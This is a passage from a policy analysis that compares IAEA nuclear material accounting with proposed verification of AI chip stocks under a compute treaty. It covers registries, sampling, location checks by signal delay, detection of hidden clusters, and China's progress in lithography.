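The method is like stocktaking in a shop. Each nuclear site has one or more material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and, when necessary, everything inside. A plant might treat its storeroom as one area and its processing line as another, so that staff can tell which one has a shortage.

Inspectors also need to know how large a shortage matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for material wasted in production. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Critics think these figures are too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces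 estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a skilled weapon maker could get a 20-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium.

How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how fast someone could turn it into bomb parts after diverting it. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations, would take 3 to 12 months. These estimates guide the detection time, which is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

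Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal does not prevent anyone from opening a container, but it shows whether someone has. Some seals have a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. If the seal is intact and the camera footage shows nothing odd, inspectors can trust their last measurement. If the seal is broken, they have to measure again, although a broken seal does not prove theft.

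At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes stock and works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

At a nuclear power station, the material stays inside numbered fuel assemblies. The IAEA calls such a plant an item facility and expects its material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero, so any other result needs an explanation. A plant that dissolves or grinds its material is a bulk handling facility. Its MUF is rarely zero, even if everyone is honest, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors then have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap.

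### How a large plant could lose many bombs' worth

To decide, they compare MUF with its standard error, the typical size of the gap that measurement errors alone would produce. They raise an alarm when MUF exceeds a chosen number of standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.645 standard errors will give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time at a plant with no missing material.

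An operator who diverted exactly that much would still escape half the time, because the errors are as likely to mask part of the loss as to add to it. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a loss, it must be larger by another 1.645 standard errors:

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

Nuclear material is hard to account for at a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent at such plants. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, and a loss must reach about 263 kg, or almost 33 significant quantities, before inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The IAEA typically accepts a false alarm rate of only 1 per cent, which raises the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

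Taking stock more often makes it easier to detect someone who steals a lot at once. If the plant did so monthly, about 667 kg would pass through in each period, the standard error would fall to about 7 kg, and a sudden loss of 22 kg would stand out. Monthly checks help much less against someone who takes a little every month. A badly calibrated instrument that reads 1 per cent high in January will probably read high in February too, so the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling.

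NPPP's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from a research project at the University of Texas at Austin, concluded that inspectors could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that made a similar complaint and blamed political as well as technical obstacles. NPPP was campaigning against the spread of these plants, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion when inspectors rely on the accounts alone, so they also need seals and cameras.

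Two discrepancies show how long it can take to find an innocent explanation. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, mostly because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent about two years and $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment before the discrepancy fell below 10 kg. At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, into a sealed cell. The accounts showed a discrepancy, and a camera inspection found the leak in April 2005, months after it began. The operator recovered the liquid. Nobody had stolen anything in either case, but a thief would have had ample time to make a bomb before inspectors knew what had happened.

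### Modules are items, but scrap behaves like bulk material

A finished AI chip module is much easier to account for than plutonium because it is a solid object with a serial number, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. Once modules leave the packaging plant, inspectors could apply the rule for item facilities, under which even one missing serial number in a million is a discrepancy. Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained GPUs would have counted as a discrepancy under any version of that rule.

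Accounting is harder earlier in production, when the items to track are wafers, dies and scrap. Nobody knows in advance exactly how many dies on a wafer will work, and plants discard the failures, so an operator could divert good chips by reporting them as rejects. Nuclear inspectors call an unverified entry, such as discarded waste, a "MUF (material unaccounted for) tuner" if a dishonest operator can adjust it until the books balance.

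At a hypothetical packaging plant that starts 10 million modules a year, inspectors know the share that pass only to within a standard error of half a percentage point, or 50,000 modules. With the same alarm rule as before, they cannot be 95 per cent sure of catching a loss of fewer than about 164,500. This is only 1.6 per cent of production, half the proportion at the plutonium plant. But if each module matched an H100 and ran at half its peak speed, that many could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under four hours.

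Fortunately, chip inspectors have a remedy that plutonium inspectors lack. A rejected die is still an object. If the plant had to keep every reject, inspectors could count them and require the account to balance exactly:

modules started − good modules shipped − rejects in store − modules still on the line = 0

Inspectors would also have to test some of the rejects, because an operator could fill the scrap store with worthless silicon and sell the good dies. They would need their own count of what entered the line, which is one reason to check wafers and memory as well. But the uncertainty of 164,500 modules exists because inspectors lack access to the scrap. Better access could remove almost all of that uncertainty, though it could not do the same for a tank of plutonium solution.

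The concentration of plants helps most here, because chip accounting resembles accounting for bulk material only inside a few factories, and a treaty body could afford to keep inspectors there all year. The IAEA has the right to inspect continuously at sites that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Spreading production across 50 smaller plants would not change the accounting at any one plant, but inspectors would have many more scrap stores to watch.

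### Checking a declared stock by sample

Once the chips are in data centres, inspectors cannot check every one of them, so they have to sample. The IAEA works out how many items to check with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items declared, D is the number missing, and n is the number inspectors check. β is the risk they are willing to accept of finding nothing wrong.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are not there. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, β is 0.05 and the formula gives 299.1, so inspectors would check 300, as in the example of Shavit's snapshots. The number rises quickly when fewer chips are missing or the stock is larger:

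| Chips declared | Chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 2,950 |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 25,900 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | about 29,900 |

Sampling is therefore good at showing that a declaration is 1 per cent short, but poor at finding a small, fixed number of missing chips in a huge stock. That is a problem for a treaty, because the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run does not grow with the number a country owns. As national stocks grow, inspectors will have to check more chips to have the same chance of detecting that enough for such a run are missing.

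Chips also come in servers, often eight to a machine. If someone removed whole servers, the 1,000 missing chips in the first example would be 125 missing servers out of 12,500, and inspectors would need to check 297 servers. An eighth as many would not be enough, because after inspectors had checked one chip in a server, checking the other seven would add almost no information.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise any fake they check. If their test caught only half of the fakes, they would have to check about 600 chips instead of 300. If they only read the labels, as at the sites where Supermicro's customers allegedly displayed replica servers, no sample would be large enough. The IAEA lists a similar method, dummy fuel assemblies, among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. For chips, the better test is to send each chip a random number and have it reply with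 a signature that only its secret key could produce.

A government could also move chips between sites so that inspectors count them twice. Nuclear inspectors counter this tactic by visiting several sites at once or arriving at short notice. Chip inspectors could also detect it by finding the same serial number at two sites, a check that isn't possible with plutonium because one kilogram can stand in for another. This check works only as long as nobody can copy a chip's identity.

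### Registers and tamper evidence

To draw a random sample, inspectors need a complete list of chips, such as the registries that Shavit and Belfield propose. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is slightly more cautious and calls registries a near-term option, meaning they need engineering work but no new research.

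*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes a similar system for mobile phones. Every phone has a unique number, and networks can refuse to connect phones reported stolen. But a phone is of little use without a network, whereas an AI chip can train a model in a building with no outside connection. A chip registry alone therefore cannot stop anyone from using a missing chip.

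Nuclear accounts have a separate code for each way material can enter or leave an area, including import, export, production, waste and accidental loss. A chip registry would need similar categories, and breakage would probably be the most open to abuse. If operators wrote off 5 per cent of their chips each year (an illustrative figure), an owner of 100,000 chips would remove 5,000 from the registry annually and could hide working chips among them. The IAEA ends safeguards on used-up material only when it is gone or cannot practicably be recovered. A chip registry could apply the same standard by requiring owners to hand over dead chips or crush them in front of an inspector.

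The first inventory is a bigger weakness. MUF shows whether material has gone missing since the last inventory, not whether the first one was complete. For chips made before an agreement, the first inventory would rest on the owner's declaration, and outside estimates of smuggled chips are too imprecise to check it. The IAEA discovered the same problem in the early 1990s, when it found undeclared material and activities in states whose declared sites it was already inspecting. It then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access. A chip treaty should include such access from the start, since it would begin with millions of chips that no inspector had seen.

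Inspectors would want an equivalent of nuclear seals so that they don't have to recount every chip at each visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for tamper evidence, which shows that someone has interfered with a device, rather than tamper-proofing, which would have to defeat every attempt. This is sensible because no one knows how to make a chip that an intelligence agency could never open, and a seal only has to make opening the chip hard to hide.

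Seals suit a nuclear store better than a busy data centre, where staff open servers to replace failed parts. If a seal covers a whole rack, legitimate repairs will repeatedly break it, and each break will require another check. One solution is to put the seal closer to the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof enclosure containing the chip and a small security processor that could destroy the chip if anyone tried to break in. They estimate that the enclosure would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Fitting it would require access to the chips, so it would not help with chips that inspectors had not yet found.

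### Locating a chip by signal delay

Visits and cameras require access to the building, but a chip's location can be checked from another country if the chip is running and connected. Satellite navigation does not suit this task. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and IAPS reports that equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

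Most proposals use signal delay instead. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply with a round-trip time of one millisecond can come from at most 150 km away. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip's key must then be within 300 km of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

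Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would give a tighter limit of 100 km per millisecond. Inspectors should use the looser limit, because a cheat could send the signal by radio. Limits based on typical internet speeds are riskier still. IAPS warns that a private line over unused fibre avoids the usual congestion and detours, so a distant chip could reply faster than inspectors expect.

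A cheat can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. Checkers therefore need landmarks near the places where chips are supposed to be, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the number needed at several dozen worldwide. The task is harder near a border. If a data centre is 100 km from one, a landmark right beside the data centre would need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond to rule out the chip being on the other side, and that limit includes the time the chip takes to sign its answer.

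IAPS expects location estimates to be precise to between 10 and 1,000 km in practice, depending on the method. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working system that locates internet devices to within 100 km over much of the area it covers. The system is designed to work even if some participants lie about their measurements. A treaty would need this feature, because China and the United States would probably each run some of the landmarks and distrust the rest.

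The most serious weakness is still that a thief could extract a chip's key and use it to make another device pass as that chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware, which a thief could not simply copy like a key. The method re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small tests, but it would need to be extremely reliable at scale, because an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms among a million chips.

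#### What is in use

The basic technique works on existing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s and notes that the Chip Security Act does not specify which method manufacturers should use. CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for location checks, quotes Nvidia as calling a software version "technically feasible to develop".

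Nvidia has since built software called Fleet Intelligence, which, according to the news site Parameter, estimates a chip's location from delays between the chip and Nvidia's own servers. The software covers only about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. It also reports to an American company, so it is of little use to a Chinese inspector.

Cost is unlikely to hold the technique back. IAPS estimates that a system for enforcing export controls would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, even less than Wessner and Sharma's estimate. Making it secure will take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software checks as near-term and versions with strong tamper resistance as still needing research. Software checks may therefore be good enough to catch a smuggler within a year or two, but a treaty needs checks that can withstand a government able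 to take a chip apart in a laboratory.

### Where the comparison fails

The most damaging difference is that chips emit no radiation. Nuclear inspectors can place detectors at a doorway to register plutonium. They can also wipe a cloth across a wall and find particles a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which may reveal undeclared work. Both methods give them a check that doesn't depend on the accounts being true. Scher and Thiergart point out that a lost chip is hard to distinguish from any other computer at a distance. If a building once held 10,000 undeclared chips, an inspector who arrived after their removal might find only empty racks and a large electricity connection. Chip inspectors therefore depend far more than nuclear inspectors on counting from the factory onwards.

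A missing AI chip loses its value within years, which helps inspectors, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a missing bomb's worth remains dangerous indefinitely. But the rules for chips would need constant revision. The IAEA can keep the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, while the number of chips that should count as significant falls as algorithms improve.

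AI chips also have far more legitimate users than separated plutonium, including banks, hospitals and universities. Safeguards let states exempt small amounts of material, and the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would similarly exempt small owners. Many honest mistakes would still need sorting out. If clerks wrongly recorded one chip in 10,000, another invented figure, the world's 20 million frontier chips would produce 2,000 discrepancies, too many for inspectors to spend two years on each, as the operator did at Tokai.

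Finally, chips can be misused without being taken away. Making a bomb from declared plutonium requires removing the plutonium, and good accounting will eventually show that it is missing. Inspectors cannot detect the misuse of chips by counting them, however well they count, because a developer can rent chips from another country and use them for a forbidden training run while every seal stays intact, every serial number matches and every location check succeeds.

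Nuclear inspectors do have some experience with misuse on site. A research reactor's operator could secretly make plutonium by placing extra uranium in the reactor, without touching the declared fuel. To detect this, the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water, calculates how much power the reactor has produced, and compares the result with what the operator declared. Compute accounting works the same way, comparing a data centre's running time with its declared work. The reactor check has a firmer basis, because a reactor's power output limits how much plutonium it could have made. A data centre's power use limits only the total amount of computing, which could have gone into running a chatbot or training a forbidden model.

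## How small a forbidden cluster can be, and whether it can be found

A government set on breaking an agreement could use chips it never declared, and the chance of finding them depends largely on how many it needs.

### From thresholds to chips and days

At its peak, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a secret project gets 40 per cent of that. With 86,400 seconds in a day:

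days needed = threshold in FLOP ÷ (chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips, as does a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. A violator with fewer chips can still complete the same run by training for longer. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly halves these times because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

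Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that a training run should last no more than about nine months, because a developer who needed longer would usually do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. An agreement that froze chips and algorithms would weaken this reason to finish quickly. A violator willing to train for two years would need fewer than half as many chips as one who wanted to finish in nine months.

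The table shows how many chips it would take to violate each of the four proposed bans. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) share the highest limit.

| Ban applies above | Proposal | Chips that reach it in 29 days | Chips that reach it in nine months | Nine-month figure as a share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 1,000 | about 106 | 0.0005% |
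| 10^25 FLOP | *Toward a Global Regime* | 10,000 | about 1,060 | 0.005% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 1 million | about 106,000 | 0.5% |

For each ban, the nine-month figure is roughly the number of unmonitored chips one violator could hold without being able to break the limit in that time. That is one chip in 190,000 for the MIRI draft and one in 190 for a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Even the looser standard would be hard to meet, since the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China would be six times the allowed number if a single buyer held them all.

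The two proposals with the same ban set different limits on cluster speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would forbid any cluster faster than 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, so a cluster at that limit would need under ten months. The lower limit gives inspectors much more time to notice that a permitted cluster is being used for banned work.

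A ban at 10^27 FLOP is easier to enforce because it forbids less, but even good enforcement would not address the concerns of a government that believes a 10^25 FLOP model could be dangerous. The MIRI draft forbids more and is harder to enforce. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft would have to search for clusters less than a ten-thousandth of its size.

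### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders can find sites of different sizes. If nobody is trying to hide them, sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could be as low as a third of the figure they adopt.

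The smaller a cluster is, the less its cooling equipment stands out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove 10 megawatts of heat. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

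Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. A utility company would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also produce one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check each one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of commercial customers in the United States alone have demand similar to a data centre of that size.

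These methods also differ in whose permission they need. Any country with satellites can photograph buildings in another country, but flying over them requires access to that country's airspace, and reading its electricity records requires help from its utilities. If a government is hiding its own site, outsiders can count only on satellites and spies.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner is hiding the site, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 H100s could reach almost 10^26 FLOP in nine months, and 100,000 could reach almost 10^27. Searching for buildings might therefore be enough to enforce the most lenient bans, but with little margin if the violator hid the site well. It would not be enough to enforce a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, even against someone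 who was not trying to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that active concealment needs much more study. Their range for hidden clusters is best read as what nobody can currently rule out, not as evidence that such clusters exist.

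The limit for satellite detection is measured in megawatts, so unless detection improves, more computing will fit below it each year as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, when its computers used about 0.2 gigawatts, and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, when they used 1.9 gigawatts. That works out at 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. At those rates, a 10-megawatt site would have held about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 9,000 in 2025.

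### The chips already sold

Inspectors could instead start from sales and ask who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, according to which named companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents (a measure of computing capacity, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips). Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

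Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, because a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

The 15.7 million figure is also less certain than it sounds, because nobody traced individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that Nvidia's sales were divided among its customers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For 2025, Epoch AI raised Amazon's share by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one, partly because of a single recent analyst estimate. Such adjustments are reasonable for measuring market power, but Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, so one percentage point of its total is over 100,000 H100-equivalents.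 That is about the most that could leak without undermining a ban at 10^27 FLOP.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified large sites that hold about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, or some 3 million H100-equivalents. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with legal powers could find many more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the US government agreed to an inventory, it could start by ordering those five companies to disclose where their chips are.

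China's share would be harder to check from outside. Epoch AI's ownership count puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Newer import data listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. The figures need not conflict, because they cover different periods and measure different things. But five percentage points of the 2025 stock is a million H100-equivalents, and an inspector would have to explain a difference of that size before accepting a declaration.

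More recent figures cover the size of the total stock better than who owns it. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock kept growing at that pace after the end of 2025, it now stands near 50 million H100-equivalents. Google's custom chips added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the total stock nine months earlier. If the share with untraced owners stayed the same, the untraced stock has also more than doubled since Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

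### How growth dilutes old chips

Fast growth helps inspectors because most of the stock is new. If the stock multiplies by 2.5 in a year, the share that is less than a year old is:

1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60 per cent

After two years of 2.5-fold annual growth, 84 per cent of the stock is less than two years old. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure measures growth in the computing power sold each quarter, but under steady growth the stock rises at the same rate, and the 2.6-fold rise in capacity is consistent with this. The pace may not last, as Epoch AI notes that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant. If the stock grew 1.5-fold a year, only a third of it would be under a year old.

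Governments should start the register early, and they can do so before agreeing on a limit. If they began recording every new chip a year before signing a treaty, about 60 per cent of the stock would already be registered when the treaty took effect.

Any chips the first inventory missed would become a smaller share of the total stock as it grew after the agreement was signed. A million undeclared H100-equivalents would make up 5 per cent of a stock of 20 million, 2 per cent after a year of 2.5-fold growth, and 0.8 per cent after two. This would help an agreement meant to stop a secret project from overtaking lawful ones, but would do little for a fixed limit on training, because the same million chips could still be used to exceed it.

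A production freeze removes this advantage. With no new chips to dilute them, the missing million would remain about the same share of the total for as long as the hardware lasted. The regime would then depend entirely on the first inventory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider its weakest part.

Even so, a strict treaty is probably better off with a freeze on chip production, because some new chips would escape tracking. If the stock grew from 50 million to 125 million H100-equivalents in a year, inspectors would have 75 million more to track. If they lost one in a thousand, 75,000 would be outside the regime, about 700 times the leak that the MIRI draft could tolerate. A ban at 10^27 FLOP could tolerate that loss once, but not every year. Continued production therefore suits a lenient agreement with excellent tracking, while a strict one needs the freeze and a very thorough search at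 the start.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms lower the dangerous amount of compute, which the arithmetic so far has treated as fixed. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given level of performance takes to halve. Epoch AI says eight months, a paper by Gundlach and colleagues implies seven and a half, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed the equivalent of six. At these rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of about three to four each year.

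*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, from December 2025, argues for a much faster rate for developers catching up to an ability that others already have. The discussion under it includes figures of 16- to 26-fold for some levels of ability. One reply calls the headline estimate too high and threefold too low. Estimates based only on the first, largest stage of training leave out gains from later training and from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs.

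The difference matters for detection. Satellites reliably find sites down to about 10,000 chips. If training a model today takes 100,000 H100s nine months, and the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer could train an equivalent model on 10,000 chips after a little over two years. If it falls twentyfold each year, the wait would be about nine months, and if sixtyfold, less than seven.

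An agreement might slow the faster rates, because some catching up depends on learning from stronger models. If nobody may train stronger models, latecomers will eventually run out of new ones to learn from, though they could still learn from those that exist when the agreement starts. The sixtyfold figure is therefore a poor forecast for a long-standing treaty, but it may be reasonable for the first year or two.

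### Training spread over many sites

Searching for large buildings works best if large training runs need them. Developers have mostly kept chips together because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods let groups of chips share results less often, so the groups can be further apart.

Ege Erdil, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* in March 2025, thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model over a network of ordinary computers, but possible to train one across several small data centres. Erdil expected this kind of training to get harder as models grew, because larger models have more data to exchange. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which low-communication methods worked better as models grew.

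Decentralized training over the internet is still far smaller than frontier training, but it has been growing faster. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that such projects have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against roughly fivefold for frontier training. It puts the largest networks at about one 300th of the speed of a frontier data centre. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about four years. It would probably take longer, because growth from a tiny base seldom keeps its early pace.

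A strict treaty allows less time than that, because a violator only has to pass a fixed limit, not catch up with anyone. A thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, so a method far too weak to break Aguirre's ban could already break the limit in the MIRI draft. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that training across small sites could exceed the draft's limit, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers.

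Linking a few very large data centres is much less of a worry for inspectors, because sites that large are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a single 10-gigawatt training run spread across such sites.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also discusses the critic Mueller's stronger objection that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This objection is overstated as long as the most capable AI depends on specialised chips. Spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a complete register would still show those chips as missing.

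### Lowering the limit or restricting research

The drafters' first reply is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but this makes hidden chips harder to find. Each tenfold cut in the threshold cuts the tolerable leak tenfold and puts a violation within reach of more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips needed to break a 10^27 FLOP ban in nine months would cost about $3.3 billion, which few organisations can spend. Breaking a 10^24 FLOP ban in the same time would require about $3.3 million worth of chips, which thousands of organisations can buy.

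The other response is to slow algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would also cover work that undermines verification, with exceptions for safe, narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

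Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how much a research ban would slow the fall in the threshold, which could determine how long a strict treaty lasts. If a ban cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would take nearly six years to fall tenfold, instead of about two. But research leaves fewer traces than a data centre, and people can share useful ideas without moving any hardware. The number of skilled people is also a poor guide to how much research is under way once AI systems can do it, a prospect that Scher and colleagues themselves raise. Those systems need chips too, so inspectors would have to check for forbidden research by finished models as well as for forbidden training.

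## How long the concentration will last

Counting new chips is easiest while a few plants make all of them. China is building its own supply chain, but some steps are much harder to copy than others. The hardest step determines how long suppliers can withhold chips, because a country that has mastered every other step still has to buy from abroad. Even without that leverage, inspectors can keep a good count as long as every AI chip passes through at least one step that few plants perform.

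### Lithography

Lithography is the hardest step. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and China has no commercial ones. The Netherlands blocked a sale to China in 2019 under American pressure, and export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out since. China makes its own AI processors with older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water. These machines can make 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer in several passes.

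China has begun to make immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna. The company had delivered five machines by the end of July, and chipmakers are now testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The machines are meant for 28-nanometre chips, a much older generation. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

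EUV is further off. China has a prototype machine, but it had produced no chips by August, according to James. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October that China is developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with problems of low power and long-term stability still to be solved. The light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, is sceptical of such announcements. Ahn told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China claimed to have an older type of lithography machine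 a few years ago, and Ahn has yet to hear of a chipmaker using it in mass production.

The most careful public forecast, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), uses ASML's history as a guide.

| Forecaster | Forecast for China |
|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | 10 to 15 years behind |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 |
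| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips in large-scale use in the mid-2030s, EUV in the late 2030s |
| Experts cited by Jo, October 2026 | Doubtful that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years |

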